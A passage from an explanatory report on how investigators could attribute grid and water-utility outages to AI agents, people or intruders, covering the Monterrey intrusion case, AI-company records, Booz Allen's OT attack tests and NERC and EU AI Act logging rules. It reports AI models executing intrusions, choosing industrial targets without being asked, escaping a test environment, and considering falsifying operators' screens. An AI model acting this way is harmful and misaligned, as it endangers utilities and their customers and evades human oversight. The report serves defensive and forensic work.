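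Suppose an intruder's agent had sent the 14:03:07 command with the credentials of `operator-114`. The log entry would look the same as one from the operator, and because `operator-114` had approved a batch of switching steps that morning, the command would seem part of the day's work. To clear the operator, investigators would need other records, such as the network address of the session or a door-badge entry placing the operator in another building. These would show that somebody else had used the account, but not whether a person or an agent had sent the command.

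Investigators can still use the utility's gateway log to rule out the voltage agent, but most of the evidence about who or what sent the command is outside the utility.

### Monterrey, January 2026

In January 2026, an intruder entered the business network of the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. It was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. In late February, researchers at the security start-up Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's own files. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* reports that the researchers had found the intruder's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, accessible online.

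Gambit asked Dragos to examine the material about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the company's analysis of more than 350 artefacts, most of them AI-written scripts. Dragos concluded that Claude was the main technical executor of the intrusion, writing, testing and refining the tools, including a 17,000-line program. OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the intruder collected and wrote reports in Spanish.

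While surveying the business network, Claude identified a server that connected that network to the industrial systems and rated the server an important target. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that two rounds of automated login attempts followed and all failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached any control system. There was no outage to explain, so the case bears only on origin and reason.

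According to a passage from Gambit's report in Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, the recovered files for the whole campaign contained 1,088 prompts from the intruder and 5,317 commands that the AI carried out in 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt, so a person was still giving directions while the AI chose many of the individual steps. Expert Insights puts the AI-assisted share of remote commands at around 75%. Any particular command could be among the other quarter, so investigators would have to find it in the session log to determine who chose it.

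The intruder remains unknown. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks, and almost the only clue SecurityWeek mentions is the consistent use of Spanish.

Gambit had a commercial interest in the story. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* notes that the company had announced $61 million in funding a week earlier. But Anthropic, which had its own records to check, investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. Its response supports the finding that the intruder used Claude but does not confirm every figure.

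### What the utility's logs would have shown

Check Point writes that researchers learned what happened only after recovering materials from servers the attacker controlled. The table compares the main findings with what the utility could probably have learned from its own logs. The last column is a judgement, because the utility has not published its logs.

| Finding | Where the evidence came from | Would the utility's logs have shown it? |
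|---|---|---|
| Somebody entered the business network | Intruder's files | Probably, if the utility kept login and network records |
| The attempt on the industrial gateway failed | Intruder's files | Yes, if the gateway logged failed logins |
| A program made the login attempts | Intruder's files | Probably, from their number and speed |
| Claude wrote the tools and chose many of the steps | Prompts, scripts and session logs | No |
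| The intruder had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems | Prompts | No |
| Identity of the intruder | Not established | No |

The fifth finding matters most for establishing why the attempt was made. Dragos found that the intruder had no prior aim of attacking industrial systems and that Claude had picked out the gateway without being asked. An investigator who saw only the repeated failed logins in the utility's logs could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the intruder had come for the water supply.

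Even the entries marked "probably" depend on the logs surviving. SC Media reports that the intruder's prompts included requests to delete logs and command history. Gambit listed Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute among the victims, but both dismissed the reported breach. They may have been right about their own systems, or lacked the records to tell.

The utility's logs would have been more useful combined with the intruder's files. An intruder could fabricate a session log to mislead whoever finds it, but fabrication becomes very unlikely if the victim's records contain the same commands at the same times.

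### Records held by AI companies

Gambit found the files because the intruder had left them exposed. If an intruder is more careful, the company that runs the AI model may have the best record. The agent's exchanges with the model pass through the company's servers, so the company could record the victim's device names, the commands and the times. These records would provide an action log and part of the decision provenance.

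AI companies have already used such records. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The same document describes a July 2026 incident in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Unlike the victim, whoever ran that test could have logged everything the model did.

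An AI company's statement about misuse may be incomplete, though. In the Mexican case, OpenAI said it had identified the user's attempts to violate its policies and that its tools had refused, according to Dataconomy. But the files Gambit recovered included 2,597 reports generated by OpenAI's models. Both could be true if the tools refused openly hostile requests but produced the reports in response to requests that looked like routine data processing. Investigators should therefore ask for all of a user account's activity, not only the part the company flagged as abuse.

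Investigators may also ask the AI provider for records too late. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for developers allowed it to keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. Anthropic's policy let it keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them. In the hypothetical outage, nobody asks about AI for 120 days. By then, records kept for only 30 days would have been gone for three months, but a flagged conversation might survive.

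Legal access to an AI company's records depends on who requests them. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally requires a warrant for the content of communications. A subpoena is enough for basic account details, such as a name, a payment method and the network addresses used to log in. While the government seeks a warrant, it can require the company to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90. A utility has no such power, so it would have to involve the police early or persuade the company to search voluntarily. Congress wrote the act for email and remote computing, and lawyers can argue about how it applies to an AI service. Investigators in another country usually need a formal request between governments, which can take months.

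Investigators first have to know which AI company to ask. The utility's logs would normally show the address of the intruder's server, not the AI service behind it. The utility could send several AI companies a list of its device names and the times of the suspicious commands, and each company could search its records for a match. But that would disclose sensitive details about the network to companies uninvolved in the intrusion.

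An account record may still not identify the intruder, who could have opened the account under a false name or taken over somebody else's. Anthropic banned the accounts in the Mexican case, and the public still does not know who used them.

#### Models that leave no company record

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. An intruder who does this has no account with a model provider to trace, and no company holds the prompts. If the intruder rents the hardware, the cloud provider may have billing and connection records, but it usually has no reason to keep the model's conversations. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a study of agents built on small language models, notes that a locally run model needs no external service, although its erratic behaviour can alert defenders.

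Intruders who run their own chat interface may still use commercial models through it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers did this in later intrusions in Latin America. The targets included water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. In such cases, both the attackers' server and the AI company might have a record of the conversation.

Intruders who want the most capable model may still have to use a company's service. The security company Frenos tested how well ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems, and three produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the strongest American one in 5.2%, so none of the three leaders was open-weight. Frenos used a simple setup and tested only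 plans, not intrusions.

The advantage may not last. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports a separate comparison in which 18 models tried to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools and feedback, then closed the gap. If better harnesses do the same for open-weight models, investigators will lack the AI company's records in more of the serious cases.

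### Sixteen minutes to the control network

In October 2026, the US contractor Booz Allen published tests of how leading AI models behave inside an industrial network. The company built an isolated mock factory in its Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that the models achieved all eight goals, the last of which was to take control of the arm and move it. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models had to pause for human approval before anything physical happened, so an unrestricted run might have been faster.

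That speed affects which records survive. Suppose a utility copies its logs to protected storage once an hour, and an intruder's agent erases the originals at the end of a 16-minute run. If the run starts at a random time, there is a 27% chance (16/60) that a copy is made during it. In the other 73% of cases, the utility would have no protected record of the run. Sending each entry to protected storage as soon as the system writes it would avoid most of this loss.

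Firewalls and other security tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. But the models mostly used the equipment's normal protocols and took steps that a skilled engineer could have taken, so a command log from such an intrusion would look much like one left by a human expert.

Failed attempts may be more revealing. In the tests, one controller at first refused a command to stop, and a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. The models often responded by changing their method. A fixed script would normally repeat the attempt, move on or stop, while a person would adapt but might need an hour to consult the manual. A sensible new approach within seconds of each failure would therefore point towards an agent, provided that the utility's equipment keeps a log of refused commands. This is a hypothesis, since Booz Allen's published results do not compare the models'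 traces with those of human intruders.

Operators' observations could also become less reliable. One model in the tests identified the possibility of sending commands to controllers and falsifying the operators' screens at the same time. Operators in Ukraine in 2015 could testify that a cursor had moved by itself. If an agent altered what operators saw, their honest testimony might contradict the relay records, and investigators would have to rely on instruments that the agent could not reach.

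### Telling an agent from a person by behaviour

Speed alone is weak evidence that an intruder used AI, because people with prepared tools can also work quickly. Booz Allen cites a 2026 report by the security company ReliaQuest in which intruders took 34 minutes to spread from the first computer to others, and four minutes in the fastest case. An agent could also wait an hour between steps, which would look like the work of a cautious person. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that AI has no problem with patience.

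*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposed framework for detecting AI that has escaped human control, considers the rhythm of activity as well as its speed. It suggests that autonomous AI works continuously or in very fast bursts. When a person directs the AI, bursts should alternate with pauses while the person reads the results and decides what to ask next. The intruder in Mexico, who gave about one prompt for every five commands, might have left a pattern like this, but a person who starts a series of scripts and checks each result would leave a similar one.

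*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) studied the related problem of finding unauthorised agents on an organisation's own computers. It tested three detectors on 12 agents and nine harmless workloads. Some of these workloads were "behavioural twins", which acted like agents but contacted an ordinary online service instead of an AI service.

| Detector | Agents found | Harmless workloads flagged | Precision (share of flagged cases that were agents) |
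|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rule 1 | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 69% |
| Behavioural rule 2 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 71% |
| Detector that identifies the AI service | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 100% |

The perfect score comes from a small test, and its confidence interval extends down to 74%. More importantly, the detector succeeded because it could identify the AI service, and it missed agents that contacted a service it could not recognise. An intruder's agent usually contacts its model from the intruder's own machine, so the utility would not see that connection. The utility would have to rely on behaviour instead, and both behavioural rules flagged every twin. On a real workstation, the second rule correctly flagged a coding agent, but it also flagged a text editor and part of Windows.

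Investigators can calculate how much a behavioural match should change their minds. If v is the behaviour they observed:

odds of an agent after seeing v = odds before × P(v | agent) / P(v | no agent)

The second rule flagged 83% of the agents and 44% of the harmless workloads, a ratio of 1.9. If investigators believed beforehand that one intrusion in ten involved an agent (odds of 1 to 9), a match would raise the odds to 1.9 to 9, a probability of about 17%. The ratio might be higher in ordinary use, because the test included deliberately difficult look-alikes. It might also be lower, because human intruders resemble agents more closely than most office software does.

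No one appears to have published a figure for how accurately investigators can tell AI-driven from human-driven intrusions into control systems. To measure this, researchers would need to run many intrusions of both kinds on the same test network and have investigators classify them without being told which were which.

A utility could also set up decoys to produce better evidence. Booz Allen describes a system that draws attackers towards false services and records their behaviour. It reports that coordinated decoys cut attackers' coverage of a test network by more than 95%, but this measures defence, not the ability to identify AI. For attribution, a decoy might contain a harmless instruction in plain language, such as a request to open a particular file. A conventional script could not act on it and most people would ignore it, so an intruder that obeyed within a second would very probably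 be using a language model.

### AI-generated scripts and Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that unidentified attackers were studying Siemens S7 controllers in the United States and preparing to disrupt them. Their report, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), states that the attackers use AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies judge that this is probably reconnaissance for later operations.

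The advisory does not explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. It includes no code samples, cites no records from an AI company and gives no confidence level for the claim. The agencies may have good evidence that they cannot publish. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that several of the agencies referred questions to the NSA and the White House, neither of which had responded by publication.

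The advice on detection would not settle the question either. Utilities are advised to look for controller traffic outside working hours, patterns "consistent with automated scripting rather than human operators", and configuration changes without a work order. These signs could reveal an unauthorised script whoever wrote it. A utility's own agent might also trigger the first two, since it is automated and works at night. A missing work order is the better test, provided the utility issues one for every change its agent makes.

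Investigators who recover a script can look for signs of AI in the code. Unit 42 found file names containing adjectives such as "creative" and "careful", and nine versions of one tool that the attackers had tried to install within two hours. It judged that these patterns suggested a language model, although a human programmer could also produce nine versions in that time. Unit 42 had stronger evidence for the intrusions in which it also found the chat interface on the attackers' server. In Poland, CERT Polska's only evidence of AI use was the style and comments of one function.

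Evidence from coding style is likely to weaken because many legitimate programmers now use AI. A maintenance script by the utility's own engineer may have the same tidy comments and file names as an attacker's tool. An attacker can also ask a model to remove the comments or imitate an older program.

As with the Polish wiper, proof that AI wrote a script would not show that an agent ran it. A person could get a script from a model, test it, and start it by hand two months later. If the script then stopped the pump, no agent would have been involved, and investigators would have to attribute the command to that person.

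## What the NERC standards require North American utilities to log

Investigators have to start with the records the utility kept, whether the utility's own agent, an intruder's agent or a person sent the 14:03:07 command. The reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) set a legal minimum for some of those records. NERC and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can both enforce the standards. The cybersecurity standards (CIP) cover logins, network traffic and software changes, while separate standards cover recordings of voltage, current and breaker positions.

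### Who has to keep logs

NERC standards apply to the bulk electric system, which broadly means transmission equipment at 100 kilovolts or more and the larger power plants. US law excludes local distribution. Under *CIP-007-6*, NERC's main logging standard, a company that only distributes power can have duties only if it owns certain equipment that protects or restores the wider grid, such as an automatic scheme that can disconnect 300 megawatts of demand. Most power cuts begin on local distribution lines, and the standards would not require utilities to keep any record of an AI agent switching those lines.

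Utilities rank the computer systems that operate the bulk electric system, which NERC calls BES Cyber Systems, as high, medium or low impact. Systems at the largest control centres are high impact. Those at many other control centres, the highest-voltage substations and some large power plants are medium impact, and the rest are low impact. FERC notes that most systems are low impact and face fewer requirements, and CIP-007 exempts companies that have only low impact systems. About 1,673 US companies must comply with CIP standards, but FERC (2026) expects only about 400 to face more paperwork under this year's revisions. Roughly that many probably own a high or medium impact system.

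Under this ranking, NERC's logging rules can cover the computer that accepts a command but not the device that carries it out. In the hypothetical outage, the SCADA server would probably be medium impact if the utility is a registered transmission operator. The relay at the North substation would probably be low impact, because the substation runs at about 138 kilovolts and the general voltage criteria for medium impact substations start at 200.

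### The events a utility must log

Requirement R4 of CIP-007-6 has four parts, each covering a different group of systems.

| Part | What the utility must do | High impact | Medium impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Log detected successful logins, failed access attempts, failed logins and malicious code | Yes | Yes |
| 4.2 | Generate alerts for malicious code and for logging failures | Yes | Only with external routable connectivity |
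| 4.3 | Keep the logs from part 4.1 for at least the last 90 days | Yes | Only at control centres |
| 4.4 | Review a summary or sample of the logs at least every 15 days | Yes | No |

A system has external routable connectivity if a computer outside its security perimeter can reach it over a two-way network connection. A utility must log a login at a medium impact substation but could delete the entry the next day, because part 4.3 does not cover those substations.

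The list does not include commands to equipment. Suppose the voltage agent logs in to the SCADA server as `svc-control` at 06:00 and keeps the session open all day. The log that part 4.1 requires would contain one successful login at 06:00 and nothing at 14:03:07. Most SCADA servers also log commands, but R4 does not specify what those entries must contain or how long the utility must keep them.

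The rule omits this because utilities keep these logs to identify and investigate cyber security incidents, which NERC defines as malicious acts or suspicious events. A mistake by authorised software isn't malicious, so it counts as an incident only if someone finds it suspicious.

The guidance attached to the standard also suggests logging when programs start and stop, and alerting on interactive logins to accounts meant for software. Both would help investigators distinguish the agent from the other possible users of `svc-control`. However, each utility decides which of these additional events to record. A utility also remains compliant if a device cannot log one of the required events.

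Another part of CIP-007 requires utilities to identify the individuals who have authorised access to shared accounts. Investigators could use this list to see which people might have sent the command. The list would not have to include the agent, or any script that uses the same account, because neither is an individual.

### Ninety days of logs and three years of paperwork

Utilities must keep, for three calendar years, evidence that they complied with CIP-007, but they do not have to keep the logs themselves that long. Under NERC's guidance, the evidence only has to show that the utility kept 90 days of logs throughout that period. Records of what happened to the older logs are one example of such evidence. An auditor in the third year could therefore confirm that the utility had kept the login entry from the morning of the outage for 90 days, long after the utility had deleted it.

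By day 120, when somebody first asks about AI, the log entry could have been gone for a month. In the earlier example of an altered relay setting, the relevant login would be 180 days old, twice the 90-day minimum retention period.

NERC or one of its regional bodies can order a utility to keep specific evidence for longer as part of an investigation, but only if that evidence still exists. The 90-day rule does not apply during "CIP Exceptional Circumstances", which include natural disasters and equipment failures. A severe outage could therefore suspend the duty to keep the logs that investigators need.

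### Equipment that cannot log

In March 2026, FERC's Order No. 919 approved 11 revised CIP standards, including CIP-007-7.1. The revisions were mainly meant to let utilities use virtual machines, which are software versions of computers that share physical hardware. NERC's *CIP-007-7*, which became version 7.1 after minor corrections, keeps the same minimum events and 90-day retention period. It also requires utilities to log events on the shared hardware that runs the virtual machines.

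CIP-007-7 also replaces "log events" with "log security events". NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-007-7* (2024) describes the extra word as a clarifier. The change is unhelpful for attributing an outage to an agent, because a utility could argue more confidently that an authorised command to open a breaker is not a security event.

FERC was more concerned about a new exception. Under the current standards, some requirements apply only "where technically feasible". To use that exception, a utility has to apply for it, justify it, protect the equipment in another way and plan to end the exception eventually. The new standards use the phrase "per system capability" instead. The utility decides for itself that a system cannot meet a requirement, documents the limit and defends the decision if an auditor asks. NERC's example of such a system is a "black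 box" device whose built-in software has few settings.

NERC argued that the number of exceptions had been stable for years and that audits would provide enough oversight. FERC disagreed. The new phrase also appears in six requirements that previously had no exception, and no NERC rule expressly obliged a utility using it to protect the system in another way. FERC approved the wording but ordered NERC to add:

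- clear criteria for using the exception, including what to document and the duty to provide alternative protection;
- mandatory reports from utilities, giving the requirement concerned, the reason for the exception and the alternative protection;
- an annual report to FERC with anonymised totals, grouped by requirement, and a discussion of the types of equipment involved.

Utilities will not need approval before using the exception. NERC has to file the first annual report 12 months after the new standards become mandatory. FERC may be able to use the report's totals to see how often utilities claim that equipment cannot log or retain security events, which would indicate how much evidence is missing across the industry. Investigators of a single outage would need the utility's own documentation, which could show that a missing login record resulted from a known limit of the equipment rather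 than tampering.

A utility could presumably also claim the exception for an AI controller that a vendor sold as a sealed box that kept no login records. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association for utilities, told FERC that some emerging technologies, as well as old ones, cannot meet every requirement.

Utilities must comply with the new standards from 1 July 2028, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies. They can adopt the standards early, at six, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026, and the first of these dates has just passed.

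### Monitoring inside the network

Older CIP standards concentrate on the electronic security perimeter, the boundary around a utility's most important control networks. Someone with access can move around inside it with little monitoring. FERC concluded in 2023 that this left a gap, because vendors and individuals with authorised access could still introduce a risk. An AI agent with authorised access could introduce a similar risk.

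NERC's *CIP-015-1* is meant to fill this gap. It applies to high impact systems, and to medium impact systems with external routable connectivity. The utility chooses where in its network to collect data, looks for anomalous activity and evaluates what it finds. It must keep data on any activity it judges anomalous at least until it has finished dealing with that activity. It must also protect monitoring data from unauthorised deletion or modification. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), also known as Order No. 907, approved the standard.

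The protection requirement addresses a problem investigators had in Poland, where attackers erased the logs on several devices. It still allows authorised deletion, so a utility can clear old data on a schedule.

The utility would probably have no record of an authorised agent's ordinary traffic. It chooses its collection points according to risk, so it may have none between the agent's computer and the SCADA server. Even if it captured the 14:03:07 command, that command would probably match its baseline of normal activity, which would include the agent's daily work. In that case, a note in the standard allows the utility to discard data that is irrelevant to the anomalies it detected.

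An earlier NERC draft of the note excused utilities only from keeping "detailed" monitoring data, such as full copies of messages. The final version omits "detailed", so utilities don't have to keep even a summary of normal traffic.

Suppose instead that the command triggered an alert, perhaps because the agent had never operated breaker 12. An analyst might look up the address, see that it belonged to the approved voltage agent and close the alert in ten minutes. The minimum retention period would end when the alert closed, so the analyst would preserve the evidence only if they already suspected the agent of a mistake.

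When trade associations objected to the cost of wider monitoring, FERC replied that utilities could reduce the amount of data they had to retain and protect by setting thresholds for alerts and establishing a baseline of normal activity. This is sensible for catching intruders, whose traffic is more likely to depart from the baseline, but it removes the traffic that investigators would want to see after an outage caused by the utility's own agent.

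#### Dates and the ordered extension

Order No. 907 also gave NERC 12 months to extend monitoring beyond the perimeter to systems that control or monitor electronic access, such as firewalls, and systems that control physical access, such as door-badge servers. An attacker who takes over one of these systems can enter the control network as a trusted user. The trade associations wanted a study first, but FERC considered the threat already well established.

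NERC's *Board of Trustees Annual Meeting* (2026) lists the extended standard, CIP-015-2, on the board's agenda for adoption on 17 June 2026. FERC approved it on 10 August by an uncontested letter order, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*. The drafting team had also added the shared hardware beneath virtual machines. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives the dates the duties begin.

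| Date | What utilities must monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | Networks inside the perimeter at control centres with high impact systems, or with medium impact systems that have external routable connectivity |
| 1 October 2029 | Access-control systems and shared hardware associated with those control centres; CIP-015-2 replaces CIP-015-1 |
| 1 October 2030 | Other medium impact systems with external routable connectivity, such as those at substations and power plants |
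| 1 October 2031 | Access-control systems and shared hardware associated with those other sites |

An outage this winter would therefore happen before any of these duties take effect. Some utilities already monitor their networks voluntarily, but Dragos found adequate monitoring in only 46% of the industrial environments it assessed. Dragos sells monitoring products, and its customers may not be typical of the industry.

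The extension may cover the tool gateway described earlier, because a program that decides which commands reach a control system arguably controls electronic access to it. If NERC's auditors agreed, a utility would have to monitor the gateway's traffic but could still discard whatever looked normal.

### Remote access, incident files and software changes

Three other CIP standards create records that investigators could use, but each has a definition that an AI agent may fall outside.

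CIP-005 governs connections across the perimeter. A utility must document why it permits each kind of traffic, so investigators could learn that the agent's computer had permission to contact the SCADA server. When a person logs in remotely to a covered system, the connection must pass through an intermediate computer and use multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a code from a phone. CIP-007 requires the intermediate computer to record logins. Together, these rules can help investigators link a session to a named employee. But NERC defines interactive remote access as access that a person initiates, and excludes communication between systems. An agent on the business network that connects through a software interface could therefore fall outside the remote access rule.

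The rules on vendor access are broader. A utility must be able to tell when a vendor has an active remote session, including one between two computers, and must be able to cut it off. These rules would cover an agent that a vendor runs from its own cloud, but they do not require the utility to record the commands sent during the session.

CIP-008 requires utilities to keep records of reportable cyber security incidents and of certain attempts to compromise their systems. These records could include evidence that would otherwise expire, such as copies of logs and network traffic. However, the duty begins only when the utility classifies an event as one of these incidents or attempts. If staff blamed the open breaker on a switching error, as staff at the small Polish heating plant initially blamed contractors, they would have no reason to keep these records.

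CIP-010 deals with changes. For each covered system, the utility must record a baseline of the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and installed security patches. It must authorise and document changes to these items and update the baseline within 30 days. It must also check high impact systems for changes at least every 35 days.

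A new version of the agent's software would appear in this record if it ran on a covered computer. New written instructions for the agent probably would not, because they are not software in the ordinary sense. Ampyx Cyber notes that a vendor can also update a hosted model without changing the baseline. A relay's pickup setting is not one of the five items, so the agent could lower it without creating a CIP-010 record.

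The revised standard, CIP-010-5, no longer relies only on a fixed baseline. According to FERC, NERC made this change because virtual machines are created and removed too quickly for the old approach. The change was not meant to capture the behaviour of AI.

### Ten days of disturbance recordings

The best evidence that NERC requires is of the electrical effects of a disturbance, which PRC-002 makes the owners of transmission equipment and power plants record. The standard applies regardless of how a utility ranks its computers, but only at selected places, chiefly the largest power plants and the substations where a short circuit would be most powerful.

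At a selected substation, the owner must record when each breaker opens or closes. It must also record voltage and current waveforms during a fault, with at least 16 samples per AC cycle. Slower recorders must capture at least 30 measurements a second and normally run continuously.

All these clocks must be within 2 milliseconds of standard time. Investigators can therefore be sure of the order of two events at different substations if their recorded times are more than 4 milliseconds apart. In the hypothetical outage, the records would show that the first line opened nine seconds before the second. But PRC-002 does not apply to the SCADA server's clock, and CIP-007 sets no clock accuracy for login logs, so investigators could have breaker times accurate to 2 milliseconds and a command time that is wrong by half a second.

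Owners have to keep the recordings retrievable for only ten calendar days, including the day of the event. If NERC, a regional body or a reliability coordinator (an organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area) asks for the data in that time, the owner has 30 days to provide it. One of them will almost certainly ask after a large blackout, but an outage affecting 40,000 customers might not prompt a request, and the minimum period would have ended long before day 120.

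PRC-028 applies similar rules to wind farms, solar farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through electronic inverters. It requires clocks accurate to within 1 millisecond for the main recordings and requires data to be retrievable for 20 days. Owners must also record fault codes and changes of operating mode from some individual inverters. Investigators of the blackout in Spain and Portugal lacked much of this detail from inside power plants. The standard is still being phased in, and a record of an inverter changing mode would not show whether an agent had ordered the change.

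### Operating personnel and AI agents

NERC's communication rules could help investigators learn why a command was given. They apply to Operating Instructions, which NERC defines as commands by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of part of the bulk electric system. "Personnel" ordinarily means people, so a command that an agent chose and sent by itself would not qualify.

On the other hand, an operator approved the agent's switching steps that morning, so one could regard the agent as the operator's tool for carrying them out. This is plausible if the agent opened breaker 12 exactly as the approved step specified, but much less plausible if the agent added the step itself.

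Whether an agent's message counts as an Operating Instruction would make little difference to the records of the 14:03:07 command. The main communication standard, COM-002, covers instructions from one person to another and requires the recipient of a spoken instruction to repeat it back. It does not require a log of commands that software sends to a breaker. The definition would matter more if the agent sent its request to another company, such as a power plant. TOP-001 normally requires the plant to obey a transmission operator's Operating Instruction, so its staff would need to know whether the agent's message counts as one.

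TOP-001 also requires utilities to keep operator logs and voice recordings for at least 90 days if they use them as evidence of compliance. These records may show why an operator issued a command. If the operator discussed the morning's switching plan by telephone or wrote it in the control-room log, that account might be gone by day 120 too.

Neither CIP-007-7 nor CIP-015-1 mentions AI. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is advisory, so it creates no logging duty. In their 2026 report on audits, FERC staff raise the issue of AI tools' access under CIP-004-7, according to Ampyx Cyber. That standard governs who may use a utility's control systems and sensitive information about them, and its rules for authorising and removing access are written for individuals.

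Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* treats the same report as a warning about change control, because the auditors found AI tools with capabilities that existing reviews had not assessed. It raises the question of which updates should make a utility reconsider a tool's access or impact ranking. Suppose a utility approves a tool to read voltages, and an update later lets the tool operate breakers. Unless the utility reviews the approval, its access records will still describe a tool that only reads data, and investigators could wrongly rule it out as the sender of a breaker command.

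The table compares the records these standards require with the three parts of attribution. The retention periods are minimums.

| Required record | Origin | Effect | Reason | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login and malware logs (CIP-007) | The account, but not which program used it | No | No | 90 days for high impact systems and medium impact control centres |
| People with access to shared accounts (CIP-007) | Possible human senders only | No | No | Three years, as compliance evidence |
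| Network monitoring data (CIP-015, from October 2028) | The sending computer, if the utility flagged the traffic | Little | No | Until the utility finishes dealing with the anomaly |
| Incident files (CIP-008) | Possibly, if the utility classified the event as an incident | Possibly | Possibly | Three years |
| Software baselines and changes (CIP-010) | No | No | The agent's software version, if it ran on a covered computer | Three years, as compliance evidence |
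| Breaker and disturbance recordings (PRC-002) | No | Yes, at selected sites | No | 10 days |
| Operator logs and voice recordings (TOP-001) | Sometimes | Little | The operator's plan, but not the agent's decision | 90 days |

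## Logging duties in European law, industrial standards and other sectors

The NERC standards require utilities to log activity on their computers, whatever software causes it. The European Union's AI Act instead requires certain AI systems to keep their own logs. Those duties do not apply yet, and many agents in power and water networks may never fall under them.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some AI in critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). The logs must help people recognise when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation in use.

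Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to *Article 12 record keeping*, these include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance document, wrongly presents similar fields as minimum requirements for all high-risk systems. For infrastructure, the provider has to work out which events matter, and Article 12 does not expressly require a record of who approved a breaker command.

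*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear delegation or weak oversight. On this broader reading, the log would also have to cover the operator's approval of the switching steps. The wording of Article 12 does not settle whether this reading is correct.

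The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it. A utility that builds its own voltage agent is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

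If a vendor runs the agent in its own cloud, the vendor may control most of the logs. Authorities can obtain them with a reasoned request, but the Act gives the utility no equivalent right, so the utility needs a contract that guarantees access. The Act also does not specify how to protect logs from tampering. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks in general, but a provider could comply without a hash chain or write-once storage.

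### When an agent counts as a safety component

AI in a power or water network is high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component in managing or operating the supply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this narrowly, requiring that the system directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting danger, preventing or limiting physical harm, or supervising another safety system. Systems that only inform, organise or optimise do not qualify, nor do those used solely for cybersecurity.

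The utility must also be a critical entity, meaning one its national government has designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the same AI system falls outside the rules when a company without that status uses it.

The draft guidelines give these examples:

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
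|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Anomaly detector supporting decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Tool that warns a control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator acts |
| Demand forecast used to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
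| Forecast of imbalances between supply and demand | No | Its link to any harm is indirect |

Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. The anomaly alert and the outage warning both leave the response to an operator, yet only the anomaly detector is high-risk.

None of the electricity examples involves AI that operates a breaker. The nearest comparison is road traffic, where the European Commission treats AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk but not AI that only analyses traffic flow. By analogy, an agent that sends switching commands is more likely to count as high-risk than one that recommends them. Classification also depends on the provider's stated purpose. Under the draft guidelines, the voltage agent would probably be high-risk if the vendor sells it to keep voltage within safe limits, but not if the vendor sells it to reduce energy losses and separate relays protect the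 equipment.

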